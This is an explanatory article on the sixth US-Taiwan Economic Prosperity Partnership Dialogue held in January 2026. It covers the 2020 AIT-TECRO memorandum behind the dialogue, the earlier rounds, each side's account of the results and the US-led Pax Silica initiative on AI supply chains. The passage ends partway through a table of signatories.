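# The Sixth US-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue: AI, Semiconductors and Drones

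## What is the US-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue?

The US-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue (EPPD) is a forum in which senior American and Taiwanese officials discuss supply chains, technology, investment and energy. The two governments founded it in November 2020, near the end of Donald Trump's first term. Its sixth round took place in Washington on 27 January 2026 and covered topics including AI supply chains, drones and critical minerals. Because the United States and Taiwan have no formal diplomatic relations, they hold the dialogue through two unofficial offices, and its founding document has no legal force.

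Taiwan matters to AI because American firms such as Nvidia design most of the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, and Taiwanese plants, above all those of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), make them. About 90% of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, according to *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects the AI boom to make Taiwan a more important partner but also to add to American unease about relying on one island.

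### Two offices in place of embassies

The lack of diplomatic relations between the United States and Taiwan dates back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communist Party founded the People's Republic of China (PRC) on the mainland, and the defeated government of the Republic of China retreated to Taiwan. The United States continued to recognise the government in Taipei as the legal government of all China until 1 January 1979, when it switched recognition to the PRC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026). In the communiqué announcing the switch, the United States "acknowledges the Chinese position" that there is one China and that Taiwan is part of it. The United States chose the word "acknowledges" carefully, because it did not endorse that position, as an earlier edition of the same briefing, *Taiwan* (2025), explains.

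A separate American statement promised that the two peoples would keep up commercial and cultural relations "without official government representation". Somebody still had to issue visas and negotiate over trade, so Congress, which the switch had mostly caught by surprise, passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979. Under the act, the United States deals with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT), a nonprofit corporation under contract to the State Department. US government personnel staff its main office in Taipei, which does much of what an embassy would do.

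Taiwan's counterpart to the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) is the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO) in Washington. A US executive order published on GovInfo recognises TECRO's authority to give assurances and take other actions on Taiwan's behalf. AIT and TECRO sign written agreements for the two governments.

The two offices have signed many agreements. AIT's *美國人民與台灣人民保持文化、商務及其他非官方關係*, a Chinese-language page, lists documents concluded since 1979, including a trade and investment framework (1994), an agreement on spent nuclear fuel from research reactors (1999), a treaty-like text on mutual legal assistance (2002) and an agreement on the transfer of frozen canine semen (2014). In November 2026 the offices announced a memorandum to set up a fellowship programme, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *US-Taiwan Relations Stronger Than Ever with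 New Fellowship Program* (2026).

The two sides do little to hide their governments' involvement. They concluded their tariff agreement in February 2026 under the auspices of AIT and TECRO, but the US trade representative and Taiwan's vice premier both attended, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer Oversees Signing of U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026).

### The 2020 memorandum

The dialogue is based on a document of the same kind. Hsiao Bi-khim, then head of TECRO and in effect Taiwan's ambassador, and Ingrid Larson, managing director of AIT's Washington office, signed it at the opening of the first round on 20 November 2020. The text, published as AIT's *MOU between AIT and TECRO* (2020), has a preamble and three short sections. It refers to AIT and TECRO as "Participants" that represent "territories" and "authorities", terms that avoid implying relations between states.

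Section 1 lists the government department behind each office: the State Department for AIT and, for TECRO, Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs or another designee that TECRO identifies in writing.

Section 2 establishes the dialogue and lists eleven fields of work:

- 5G and later telecommunications networks
- an open and secure internet
- secure and transparent investment
- supply chains and manufacturing
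- science and technology as they bear on the economy
- global health, including pandemic preparedness
- women's economic empowerment
- infrastructure finance
- logistics, including air cargo rights
- investment and joint research in semiconductors and advanced manufacturing
- energy

The list does not include AI or drones, but it is explicitly open-ended, and the same section lets participants add and "re-calibrate" subjects before each meeting. Later rounds could therefore cover both without an amendment to the text.

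The section also permits working groups without requiring them. According to AIT's *Fact Sheet To be Released by AIT and TECRO* (2020), which accompanied the memorandum, the two sides intended to set up such groups, whose conveners would report progress at each annual meeting. The next morning, the director of AIT's Taipei office described them as already set up: "We set up working groups to take action" (Christensen, 2020, *Remarks by AIT Director W. Brent Christensen*). After the sixth round, more than five years later, Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, announced that the two sides would "prepare to establish working groups" on issues of mutual concern (Taiwan's Presidential Office, 2026, *President Lai holds press conference on Taiwan-US Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue*). It is unclear whether the original groups had lapsed or did not cover the new subjects.

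The memorandum states only that the participants will meet "at such time as mutually decided". The idea of a yearly meeting, alternating between Washington and Taipei, comes from the fact sheet.

Under Section 3, the memorandum "does not create legally binding rights or obligations", and all activity under it depends on available money and each side's existing laws. If the two sides disagree over its meaning, they intend to consult; there is no arbitration or penalty. Either side can leave at any time, though it is expected to give six months' written notice. Cooperation starts on the day of signature and "is expected to continue for a period of five (5) years", after which the participants may extend it in writing for further five-year periods.

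The memorandum therefore does not oblige either side to hold meetings or reach agreements. Joseph Wu, Taiwan's foreign minister at the time, considered it much more significant. According to Taiwan News, he told reporters that it institutionalised talks between the governments, which would continue whoever was in office. Trump had just lost an election, and people in Taipei were unsure whether the dialogue would outlast his presidency. *Taiwan and US sign MOU for annual economic talks* (Wu and Hetherington) reports that the minister cited as a precedent the Global Cooperation and Training Framework, a US-Taiwan programme for sharing expertise with other countries, which had begun in 2015 under different leaders on both sides and had grown since.

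### Five rounds, 2020 to 2024

Keith Krach, the US under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, led the first round from Washington. John Deng, a Taiwanese minister without portfolio, led Taiwan's side by video from Taipei, while Chen Chern-chyi, a deputy economics minister, took a delegation to Washington, as Taiwan News reported.

The agenda reflected the concerns of that year. The fact sheet lists pandemic supplies first, as Taiwan was a large maker of protective equipment and the United States of vaccines and medicines. Next is 5G security, where Taiwan had already joined the "Clean Path", an American initiative to keep Chinese equipment out of mobile networks. The agenda also covered investment screening, infrastructure in the Indo-Pacific and women's economic participation, but Deng told reporters afterwards that both sides had put semiconductors first.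 Wang Mei-hua, the economics minister, saw TSMC's decision to invest in the United States as the foundation for that work.

Deng also said that a bilateral trade agreement, which Taipei badly wanted, had not come up in the dialogue. That subject belonged to the separate talks under the 1994 trade and investment framework.

Jose Fernandez took over Krach's post under President Joe Biden and led the next four rounds, all from Washington. The second round, on 22 and 23 November 2021, was entirely virtual, with Wang and the science minister, Wu Tsung-tsong, on the Taiwanese side. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that chip supply chains topped the agenda. The official summary, AIT's *Joint AIT and TECRO Media Note* (2021), also listed a new item, economic coercion, which means using trade, investment or market access to force a political concession.

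The South China Morning Post reported that the talks touched on American support for Lithuania, which had recently let Taiwan open a representative office, and that Beijing objected to the dialogue. China later imposed an embargo on Lithuania over its closer ties with Taiwan, according to the Congressional Research Service.

By the third round, held virtually on 14 December 2022, coercion had moved to the top of the list. The State Department's release, reproduced in Caribbean News Global's *Third US-Taiwan economic prosperity partnership dialogue concludes*, names only two other subjects, supply chains and a secure energy transition. Health and 5G were no longer listed. Energy was an obvious subject to include, since Taiwan imports almost 98% of the energy it uses.

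In the fourth round, on 8 December 2023, Wang led by video from Taipei while Chen again travelled to Washington to join Fernandez, according to Taiwan News. AI entered the public record of the dialogue in this round, though indirectly, through an agreement to train more semiconductor workers to meet the demands of AI and industrial automation, as Taiwan Today's *Taiwan, US stage 4th Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* (2023) reported, citing Taiwan's foreign ministry. The two sides also discussed critical minerals and an agreement to avoid double taxation, and both subjects came up again in 2026.

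Fernandez led the fifth round on 23 October 2024, again virtually from Washington. Participants included Taiwan's new economics minister, J.H. Kuo, and its representative in the United States, Alexander Yui. The U.S. Department of State's *The 2024 Fifth U.S.-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* (2024) again lists coercion first, followed by supply chains and investment, tax barriers and energy.

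This shift from health and 5G towards coercion and supply chains is real, but the evidence for it consists of press notes, and officials choose what to include in those. In 2021, for example, Taiwan's economy ministry told the press that the two sides had also discussed public health and green energy, but the joint note mentions neither. Semiconductors were always on the agenda, though officials presented them in 2020 as a field for joint investment and research, and later emphasised maintaining supplies under Chinese pressure.

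The dialogue's results are harder to identify. The clearest is a science and technology agreement, which AIT and TECRO signed on 14 December 2020. In *AIT and TECRO Sign an Agreement on Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2020), the U.S. Department of State presented it as building on the first round. At that round, just over three weeks earlier, the two sides had announced only that they intended to negotiate an agreement, so much of the drafting was presumably already done. The second round produced plans for a Digital Economy Forum and for a business advisory group whose members both sides would choose. In 2024 the US International Development Finance Corporation, which funds projects abroad and sent officials to the fifth round, announced that it would co-invest with Taiwan in the Western Hemisphere and the Indo-Pacific, according to an earlier edition of the Congressional Research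 Service's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade and Economic Relations*.

The dialogue has produced few signed agreements in four years, but that may be a poor measure of its value because the two governments negotiate trade elsewhere. In 2022 they launched the US-Taiwan Initiative on 21st-Century Trade, which led to a first agreement within a year, and the 2026 tariff deals came from another set of negotiations. The dialogue lets the State Department and several Taiwanese ministries regularly discuss matters that fit none of those channels, most obviously coercion. The value of these discussions is difficult to judge from outside because the public notes rarely go beyond a list of topics.

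### The missed year and the expired term

No round took place in 2025. The sixth round came in January 2026, fifteen months after the fifth. Hou reported for the news site Focus Taiwan that it was the first since Trump had returned to office a year earlier. From April 2025 Taiwan's negotiators were busy with talks on Trump's new tariffs, which lasted nine months by Lai's count and may well have left no time for the dialogue. Joseph Wu's prediction therefore came only partly true, because the dialogue survived two changes of president in Washington but missed a year after the second.

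The memorandum's term ended during the same gap, on 20 November 2025, five years after it was signed and almost ten weeks before the sixth round. No public record of a written extension has come to light, and Lai did not mention one when he briefed the press on that round in February 2026. AIT and TECRO may have extended it by letter without announcing it, or they may have continued without an extension.

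Whether the memorandum has lapsed probably makes little practical difference, because it created no obligations and officials can meet without it. Both governments have treated the dialogue as ongoing. Lai called the January meeting the "sixth annual" round, and in November 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed the dialogue among current US-Taiwan channels as one that "meets annually". If the memorandum did lapse, the loss would be mostly symbolic, since Taipei had valued it as a sign that the talks did not depend on who governed in Washington.

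The sixth round, in January 2026, seems to have been the first at which the two heads of delegation met in person. Lai described it as the first in-person meeting between the two sides' principal representatives since the first round in 2020, but Deng had led that round from Taipei by video.

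## What happened at the sixth round, and what did each side say was agreed?

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, and Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economics minister, co-chaired the sixth round in Washington on 27 January 2026. The talks went ahead despite a severe winter storm that had brought a state of emergency to the city and temporarily closed federal offices, according to President Lai's remarks of 3 February, published by Taiwan's Presidential Office. Helberg and Kung looked on as AIT and TECRO signed a joint statement on economic security and on Pax Silica, a US-led grouping to secure supply chains for AI and semiconductors.

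Taipei stressed that the two co-chairs had met in person. *The 2026 Sixth Taiwan-U.S. Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue (EPPD) Concludes* (2026), from Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs, mentions this in its opening paragraph. Lai told reporters that this gave the meeting "significant importance" for relations with the United States, but did not explain why.

The likely reason is rank, since the officials who travelled for earlier rounds were more junior. Taiwan sent a deputy minister, and the State Department sent deputy assistant secretaries in the weeks of the third and fifth rounds. China routinely objects to any meeting between American and Taiwanese officials, and a minister's visit is harder to overlook than a video call. By receiving Kung in Washington, the Trump administration showed that it would accept some friction with Beijing to hold the dialogue, or at least Taipei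 could present it that way.

### Two lists of topics

The State Department issued a media note on the day of the talks, and Taiwan's economy ministry followed with a statement on 28 January. Taiwan's foreign ministry also published a release on much the same topics. *US calls Taiwan 'vital partner' after high-level tech and AI talks*, a Reuters report in The Star, quotes most of the American list. The economy ministry sorted its results into seven areas, and Hammond-Chambers details each in *Taiwan and US Announce Moves To Boost Supply Chain Security*, an update from the consultancy BowerGroupAsia. The table sets the two lists side by side.

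| Subject | State Department | Taiwan's economy ministry |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chains | Supply chain security as it relates to AI | Partnerships in AI and advanced robotics; Chinese-language training data |
| Digital infrastructure | Listed as a topic | Low-Earth-orbit satellites, undersea cables, open networking, 6G |
| Critical minerals | Cooperation | Mining, refining, new sources, recycling of electronic waste |
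| Drones | Certification of components | Routes to certification; a supply chain without China |
| High-tech talent | Not listed | AI training; a possible "AI academy" |
| Third countries | Cooperation, no region named | Projects in shared priority regions, including the Philippines and Latin America |
| Tax and investment | Tax-related barriers to investment | Double taxation; coordination on investment screening |
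| Economic coercion | Progress in responding to it | Not one of the seven areas |

The two lists are consistent, but the Taiwanese one is much more specific. The economy ministry also reported a plan to set up working groups, and said both sides agreed that peace and stability in the Taiwan Strait were crucial to the world's economic security and prosperity. The American note mentions neither point. The State Department may well have agreed to the statement about the Strait at the talks but preferred to keep security language out of an economic note. Taipei had good reason to publish the statement, since it ties the world's economic interests to Taiwan's safety.

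Coercion is the only subject on the State Department's list that is missing from the economy ministry's seven areas. This may be because Chinese pressure is more a matter for Taiwan's foreign ministry, whose release does cover it.

Neither the State Department's note nor the foreign ministry's release uses the word "semiconductor", which is odd because the US is the main designer of advanced chips and Taiwan is the main maker. They mention chips only indirectly, through AI supply chains and Pax Silica, although both sides had put chips first in 2020. A plausible explanation is that the two governments had just dealt with chips in a separate deal, reached earlier in January 2026, which cut US tariffs on Taiwanese goods and promised more Taiwanese investment in American semiconductor production.

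Energy, a regular subject of the earlier rounds, is also missing from both the ministry's seven areas and the American topics that Reuters quoted. The change of president in Washington probably contributed to the omission, since Taiwan still depended on imported fuel.

### "Vital partner"

Reuters took the words "vital partner" in its headline from the State Department's note. The department wrote that Taiwan "is a vital partner on these and other important economic initiatives" and, in the same sentence, that its advanced manufacturing sector "plays a key role in fueling the AI revolution". "These" seems to refer to Pax Silica and cooperation on economic security, which the department had just described. The compliment therefore concerns economic work and has no bearing on Taiwan's legal status or on whether the United States would defend the island.

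The phrase was new for notes on the dialogue, as those on the second, third and fifth rounds contain no praise of this kind. In the U.S. State Department's *2021 U.S.-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue (EPPD)* (2021), both sides welcomed a chance to "strengthen the robust economic partnership between the two economies". The same words appear in the department's *The 2022 Third U.S.-Taiwan Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue* (2022) and its 2024 note. They compliment the relationship and would suit almost any trading partner. The closest precedent is the American Institute in Taiwan's *Fact Sheet To be Released by AIT and TECRO* (2020), which described the two sides as "natural economic partners".

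But American officials had been calling Taiwan vital in other documents for years. In November 2019, under the first Trump administration, Stilwell, Isley and Steff (2019), officials at the State, Agriculture and Commerce departments, wrote to US governors to encourage ties with the island. They concluded, "Taiwan is a vital U.S. partner and a democratic success story." The same departments used almost the same sentence in letters in February 2023, under Biden (Taipei Times, 2023).

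In letters dated 16 June 2026, after the sixth round, the three departments warned governors and business leaders that Chinese diplomats regularly contacted American local governments and companies to discourage them from dealing with Taiwan, often misdescribing US policy. The letter to governors again called Taiwan "a vital US partner and democratic success story", according to The Straits Times' *US says China trying to discourage states, businesses from engaging with Taiwan* (2026).

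This stock phrase has stayed in use through two changes of president, so its appearance in January did not mark a new policy. The wording has changed little, but Taiwan has risen among the United States' trading partners, from eleventh in the 2019 letter to eighth in the 2023 letters. By November 2026 the State Department was calling it the fourth largest.

Officials have also used parts of the January sentence without the words "vital" and "indispensable". At the time of a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026, a State Department spokesperson repeated the half about manufacturing and the AI revolution almost word for word, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). In November, Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States could not win its technological contest with China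 without Taiwan, an "indispensable" partner. Voice of America's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) carried the State Department's emailed response. The spokesperson called Taiwan a global leader in the digital economy, advanced manufacturing and public health, and "a vibrant democracy", and welcomed TSMC's latest $100 billion of investment in the United States. Neither "vital" nor "indispensable" appeared in the passages Voice of America quoted.

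Taipei prefers the word "indispensable", which Lai had used in February to describe both sides. It is a stronger claim than "vital partner" because it implies that the United States has no substitute for Taiwan. Washington has been spending heavily to find one, at least for chips.

### What the two sides signed, promised and discussed

AIT and TECRO signed one document at the round, the joint statement on Pax Silica and economic security. Reuters referred to "statements", but the economy ministry gives a single title that covers both subjects. Reports of the round also mention a drone agreement between Taiwan's government-sponsored Industrial Technology Research Institute and an American industry association. The two bodies signed it before the talks began, according to Tseng, Mazzetta and Huang (2026), in *Taiwan, U.S. to agree several areas of economic security cooperation*. Neither is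 a party to the dialogue, so the agreement is better understood as something the officials could cite than as something they negotiated that day.

The clearest promise was to set up working groups. The economy ministry wrote that the two sides "plan to establish working groups on important cooperation topics", slightly firmer wording than Lai used a week later. Neither the ministry's English summary nor Lai's remarks specified how many groups there would be, who would sit on them or when they would start.

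Most of the rest was discussion. The English summary is headlined "Seven Key Agreements", but its text describes seven areas on which "discussions focused" and in which both sides "explored ways" to deepen the relationship. Tseng and colleagues, reporting the ministry's statement for Taiwan's Central News Agency, wrote of "consensus", which suggests more than discussion but less than agreement.

The verbs in the ministry's list, as Hammond-Chambers gives it, are a fair guide to how far each subject had progressed. The two sides would "explore" cooperation on satellites, undersea cables and projects in third countries, and "exchange views" on an AI academy. The entry on drones is more definite: they would develop routes to certification that lead to market access. They would also "accelerate" work on double taxation, which implies that some was already under way. None of the seven entries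 has a budget or a deadline.

The discussion still has some value because it lets officials keep subjects such as double taxation on the agenda, even though they cannot settle them in the dialogue. Taiwan has long sought an agreement to stop both governments taxing the same income, arguing that it would encourage investment, and the State Department listed tax barriers after both the fifth and sixth rounds.

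### How much did the round deliver?

Hammond-Chambers gives the best-known sceptical verdict on the round in his update, writing that "at first glance" it "fits the classic EPPD mold: an agenda-heavy but deliverable-light outcome", with shared language and future working groups instead of measurable policy changes. The record supports this, as the round produced one signed statement and a plan to organise further talks.

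But the update also relates the round to the Trump administration's National Security Strategy of December 2025, which made deterring a conflict over Taiwan a priority and linked that aim to the island's dominance in semiconductors. The strategy called for American forces able to deny aggression along the "first island chain", the islands running from Kamchatka in Russia to Borneo. On this reading, the dialogue is turning from a forum for trade and investment into a way to help Taiwan withstand disruption and coercion. Satellites and better-protected cables would keep Taiwan connected in a crisis, and drone makers with no Chinese suppliers could continue production if Beijing cut off parts. The choice of the Philippines, also part of the island chain, would extend this effort beyond Taiwan.

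The interpretation is reasonable. Reuters also noted that Taiwan was expanding its use of low-orbit satellites as a back-up in case China cut its cables during an attack. Still, Hammond-Chambers infers the link between the agenda and the National Security Strategy from their overlapping priorities, and cites no official who designed the agenda with the strategy in mind. Some agenda items also fit the theory poorly. Chinese-language text for training AI models and relief from double taxation may be useful, but they would do little for a blockaded island. Even if the theory is right, it explains why the subjects on the agenda matter, but not how much the two sides achieved on them in January.

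President Lai described the round much more warmly on 3 February, citing "fruitful results" and calling it "the most diverse and comprehensive EPPD to date". Lai said that cooperation with the United States now extended beyond any single industry, and that the two sides would promote "substantive initiatives" in supply chain security, certification of drone components and the removal of tax barriers. Lai grouped the talks under four "pillars" (supply chain security, critical minerals, third countries and bilateral cooperation), while the economy ministry had counted seven areas.

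These claims are mostly about the breadth of the agenda, which Lai and Hammond-Chambers hardly dispute. Lai treated the range of subjects as an achievement in itself, while Hammond-Chambers wanted to see what the discussions produced.

Even the claim about breadth is open to doubt. The 2020 fact sheet also listed seven areas of cooperation, and they were arguably more varied, ranging from medical supplies and 5G to women's economic participation. In 2020 the two sides "committed to explore ways" to work together on screening foreign investment, and they named Latin America as a place for joint infrastructure projects. Both subjects were on the list again in 2026, still described as things to explore and strengthen. Officials may have done a good deal of work on them in between, but the public accounts do not show it.

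Lai also had a political reason to present the round as a success. Taiwan's legislature still had to approve the tariff deal, and in the same appearance Lai urged its members to "rise above partisan divides" and safeguard what the negotiators had won. A productive meeting in Washington helped support the argument that closer economic ties were bringing results.

### The working groups and the next round

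More than ten months later, there is no public sign that any of the promised working groups has met, though officials could have convened one without publicity. The two governments do not appear to have held a seventh round or announced a date for one.

Taipei still treats the dialogue as active. On 6 October 2026 Hsiao Bi-khim, who signed the 2020 memorandum and is now Taiwan's vice president, spoke at the 75th anniversary of the American Chamber of Commerce in Taiwan. In the text of the speech in 報新聞's *蕭美琴出席台灣美國商會75周年 盼深化台美科技產業合作* (2026), she listed the dialogue first among four channels through which the two sides were expanding cooperation on AI, digital infrastructure, critical minerals, supply chain security and training, followed by the investment memorandum, the tariff agreement and Pax Silica. She did not mention a working group or a coming round, although American executives would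 have been a natural audience for such news.

It is too early to call the seventh round late. Past gaps between rounds have ranged from ten to fifteen months, so a meeting in early 2027 would fit the pattern. After the second round, though, the two offices said in the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint AIT and TECRO Media Note* (2021) that they expected to reconvene in 2022, and they did. Neither Lai nor the economy ministry's summary gave a year for the seventh round.

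The American side has led all six rounds from Washington, despite the 2020 plan to alternate with Taipei. If the co-chairs want to follow that plan and meet in person again, a US under secretary will have to fly to Taipei, and Beijing would probably object more strongly to that than to Kung's trip.

Officials have since taken up several of the January subjects in other settings. Isabel Hou, Taiwan's deputy minister of digital affairs, attended the Pax Silica summit in June, where Helberg presented a customs scheme for trusted cargo and a training programme for engineers and entrepreneurs. In August Helberg met another American official, Raymond Greene, the director of AIT's Taipei office, and wrote afterwards that the United States was working with Taiwan through Pax Silica to secure the supply chains behind AI, according to *美官员称与台湾合作保障AI关键供应链* (2026), a report by the Russian state news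 agency Sputnik.

Training has produced the most concrete activity. On 31 August AIT opened a two-day summit in Taipei on the semiconductor workforce, with 150 people from government, industry and universities. Greene announced there that a US-funded scholarship would bring two additional graduate students to a Taiwanese university in 2027. He also mentioned a private $20 million gift to the University of Arizona for study abroad, potentially including Taiwan. A Taiwanese education foundation and the charitable arm of SEMI, a chip industry association, signed a memorandum of intent. The summit fits what the two sides discussed in January, since high-tech talent was one of the economy ministry's seven areas. But Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan, U.S. to boost semiconductor workforce cooperation* (2026) does not connect it to the dialogue, and the two governments had already agreed at the fourth round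 in 2023 to train more chip workers.

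## What is Pax Silica, and why has Taiwan endorsed it without signing?

Pax Silica is a US-led initiative to secure everything AI systems depend on, from minerals, energy and chips to data centres, networks and models. The State Department launched it at a summit in Washington in December 2025, about six weeks before the sixth round of the dialogue. Jacob Helberg, the American co-chair of that round, is the initiative's architect, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

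Governments join Pax Silica by signing a short text, the Pax Silica Declaration. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips the initiative exists to protect. It has not signed the declaration, but it endorsed the principles in the January joint statement.

### What signatories commit to

The declaration's signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and build more of the AI technology stack with suppliers they trust. They list eight parts of the stack, from software and "frontier foundation models" to minerals refining and energy. The full text appears in the Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025).

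They also object to "non-market practices", above all overcapacity and dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices), and want to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". American officials often make these complaints about Chinese industry, though the text never names China. Focus Taiwan described the initiative as a way to reduce dependencies, including on China.

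The Pax Silica declaration uses noncommittal verbs throughout, such as "recognize", "believe", "encourage", "seek" and "intend". Its strongest commitment is that signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, which only requires them to try. It has no deadlines, budget or secretariat, and no procedure for joining or leaving. A government could sign it and take no action without breaching it. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), called it "non-binding" two days after the summit. The 2020 memorandum behind the dialogue is also non-binding, but it has a fixed term and a notice period.

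The loose wording probably helped attract members. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates do a great deal of business with China and might have hesitated over a text that required them to restrict Chinese companies.

### The customs scheme and other projects

Any practical effect has to come from the projects the State Department runs under the Pax Silica name. In March 2026 the department announced a Pax Silica Fund and said it intended, "working with Congress", to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to it. Xavier reports in *US To Allocate $250 Mln In Foreign Aid* that the money would support mining, mineral processing, infrastructure and manufacturing that help secure semiconductor supplies. The department describes the fund as seed money to attract private and allied investors.

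Helberg presented more projects at the second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026. The most developed is PaxPass, a scheme to speed trusted AI-related cargo through customs. The U.S. State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, a call for bids, explains how the scheme works and calls it by that more formal name.

First, customs agencies would feed the system the security filings and cargo data they already collect, along with optional documents such as invoices. An AI model would look for anomalies and alert customs, tax and port officials. Next, the system would add x-ray images and photographs of the goods, to check whether the contents and quantities match what the shipper declared. Shippers whose goods pass would enter a registry and qualify for a "Fast Lane" at the border. Finally, a cryptographically signed log would follow each shipment from the freight facility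 to its destination port, so a buyer could see where a component came from and who had handled it.

The department wants the platform to replace what it calls "strategic competitors' insecure national transportation and logistics platform". The phrase presumably refers to LOGINK, a Chinese state-backed system that shares shipping data with foreign ports.

Panama would try the scheme first. The department would then choose other participants, and Taiwan is one of 21 "priority countries and economies" listed in the call for bids.

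The $50 million for PaxPass is less certain than first reported. Focus Taiwan reported in June that the United States had committed the sum. But the call for bids describes it as "pending availability of funds", and by 12 August the State Department was saying that it "seeks to commit up to" $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*. The department's *Questions and Answers* (2026) for bidders shows that the money also has to cover both Panama and the later participants. The department had hoped to start work on 30 September. In early December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) still called the $250 million fund "proposed" and asked how the department would finance and monitor both commitments.

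Helberg also introduced Foundry School, which the State Department created with Stanford University to train entrepreneurs, engineers and manufacturing leaders from Pax Silica economies.

The summit's third product was the Declaration on AI Opportunity, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. Its signatories favour "pro-growth" regulation of AI, cross-border venture capital and joint exports of AI technology to partner countries. Helberg said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

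Signing this text is separate from joining Pax Silica, and more governments have signed than joined. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) counts 35 "countries and regions" as signatories. "Regions" could include Taiwan, but it could also refer to the European Union, so the phrase doesn't establish whether Taiwan signed.

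In the Philippines, tens of thousands of people have protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026).

### Does it matter that the declaration is non-binding?

Critics say that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that its membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists these criticisms but considers the initiative better placed than similar groupings.

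An earlier commentary from the same think tank, ORF America's *Pax Silica Will Under-Deliver without Further Steps*, expressed more concern about American policy. In the week of the first summit, the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia sell its advanced H200 chips to China. The commentary argued that this did not fit the stakes officials had described at the summit. A binding text might have exposed the conflict sooner, although the United States seems unlikely to have signed one that limited its own export decisions.

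Helberg responds that Pax Silica is "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", in which partners try out ideas and expand the ones that work. This is a fair reply to the complaint about legal force, because governments can build a customs system without a treaty, and negotiating a treaty among two dozen parties would take years. But it also means that the initiative has to be judged by its projects, and the largest sums attached to them still depended on Congress or on available funds months after the announcements.

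The initiative gained a little more structure in November 2026, when the United States and nine partners, including India, signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026).

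Beijing's objection is different. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the ten of building "an exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security. The Chinese writers evidently do not think the initiative is harmless just because it lacks legal force.

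### The January joint statement

AIT and TECRO signed the "Joint Statement on the Pax Silica Declaration and U.S ..." on 27 January 2026. Lin (2026), in *Lai*, quotes the State Department's text, in which the two sides "endorse the principles of the Pax Silica Declaration". They also agree to "work together to further deepen our economic cooperation" and to coordinate closely with the governments that have signed the declaration.

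President Lai said the statement affirmed a "roadmap" for cooperation, but neither clause sets a date, a sum of money or a task. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, the two sides also agreed to promote prosperity, economic security and technological progress, the three aims in the declaration's opening sentence.

American drafters seem to have borrowed the wording of Taiwan's statement from one that Japan and the United States signed on 11 December 2025, the eve of the first Pax Silica summit. Both statements promise to "work together to further deepen our economic cooperation, in close coordination with" others. Japan's statement refers to "stakeholders" in the two countries, while Taiwan's refers to the Pax Silica signatories, which treats Taiwan as a partner of that group rather than a member. Japan also signed the Pax Silica declaration, but Taiwan signed only its bilateral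 statement.

Lin notes that the joint statement did not address whether Taiwan would become a signatory, and that Taiwanese government agencies had not clarified the matter by 3 February. Chen, Ma and Gorin, in *Washington Talks Boost US-Taiwan Cooperation on AI, Supply Chains*, reported that it was unclear whether Taiwan had officially signed up, while Chuang's headline, *Taiwan invited to join Trump's Pax Silica initiative*, described an invitation.

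### Who has signed, and where Taiwan stands

Pax Silica had seven founding signatories, although sources differ on the number: Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. MDDI names all seven and should be reliable on this point because it is part of a government that signed. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American think tank, gives the same list.

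Hou, reporting on the sixth round, wrote that Pax Silica had grown from eight signatories to 11. Both figures appear to be one too high, because a few days later Lin named ten: the original seven plus Greece, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists nine founders, including the Netherlands, which did not sign until June 2026.

The group then grew quickly. At the second summit, American officials announced nine new signatories, including Germany, the Netherlands and the EU, although MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) counted ten. The State Department put the total at 24 when the summit closed, according to CNA's *美主導矽盛世倡議成員增至24個 聚焦AI供應鏈安全* (2026). ITIF counted 25 members by August, and reports in early November gave the same number. The difference may depend on whether the count includes the EU, since Bean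 lists 24 countries plus the EU.

| Date | Signatories | Taiwan's standing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 | Guest contributor |
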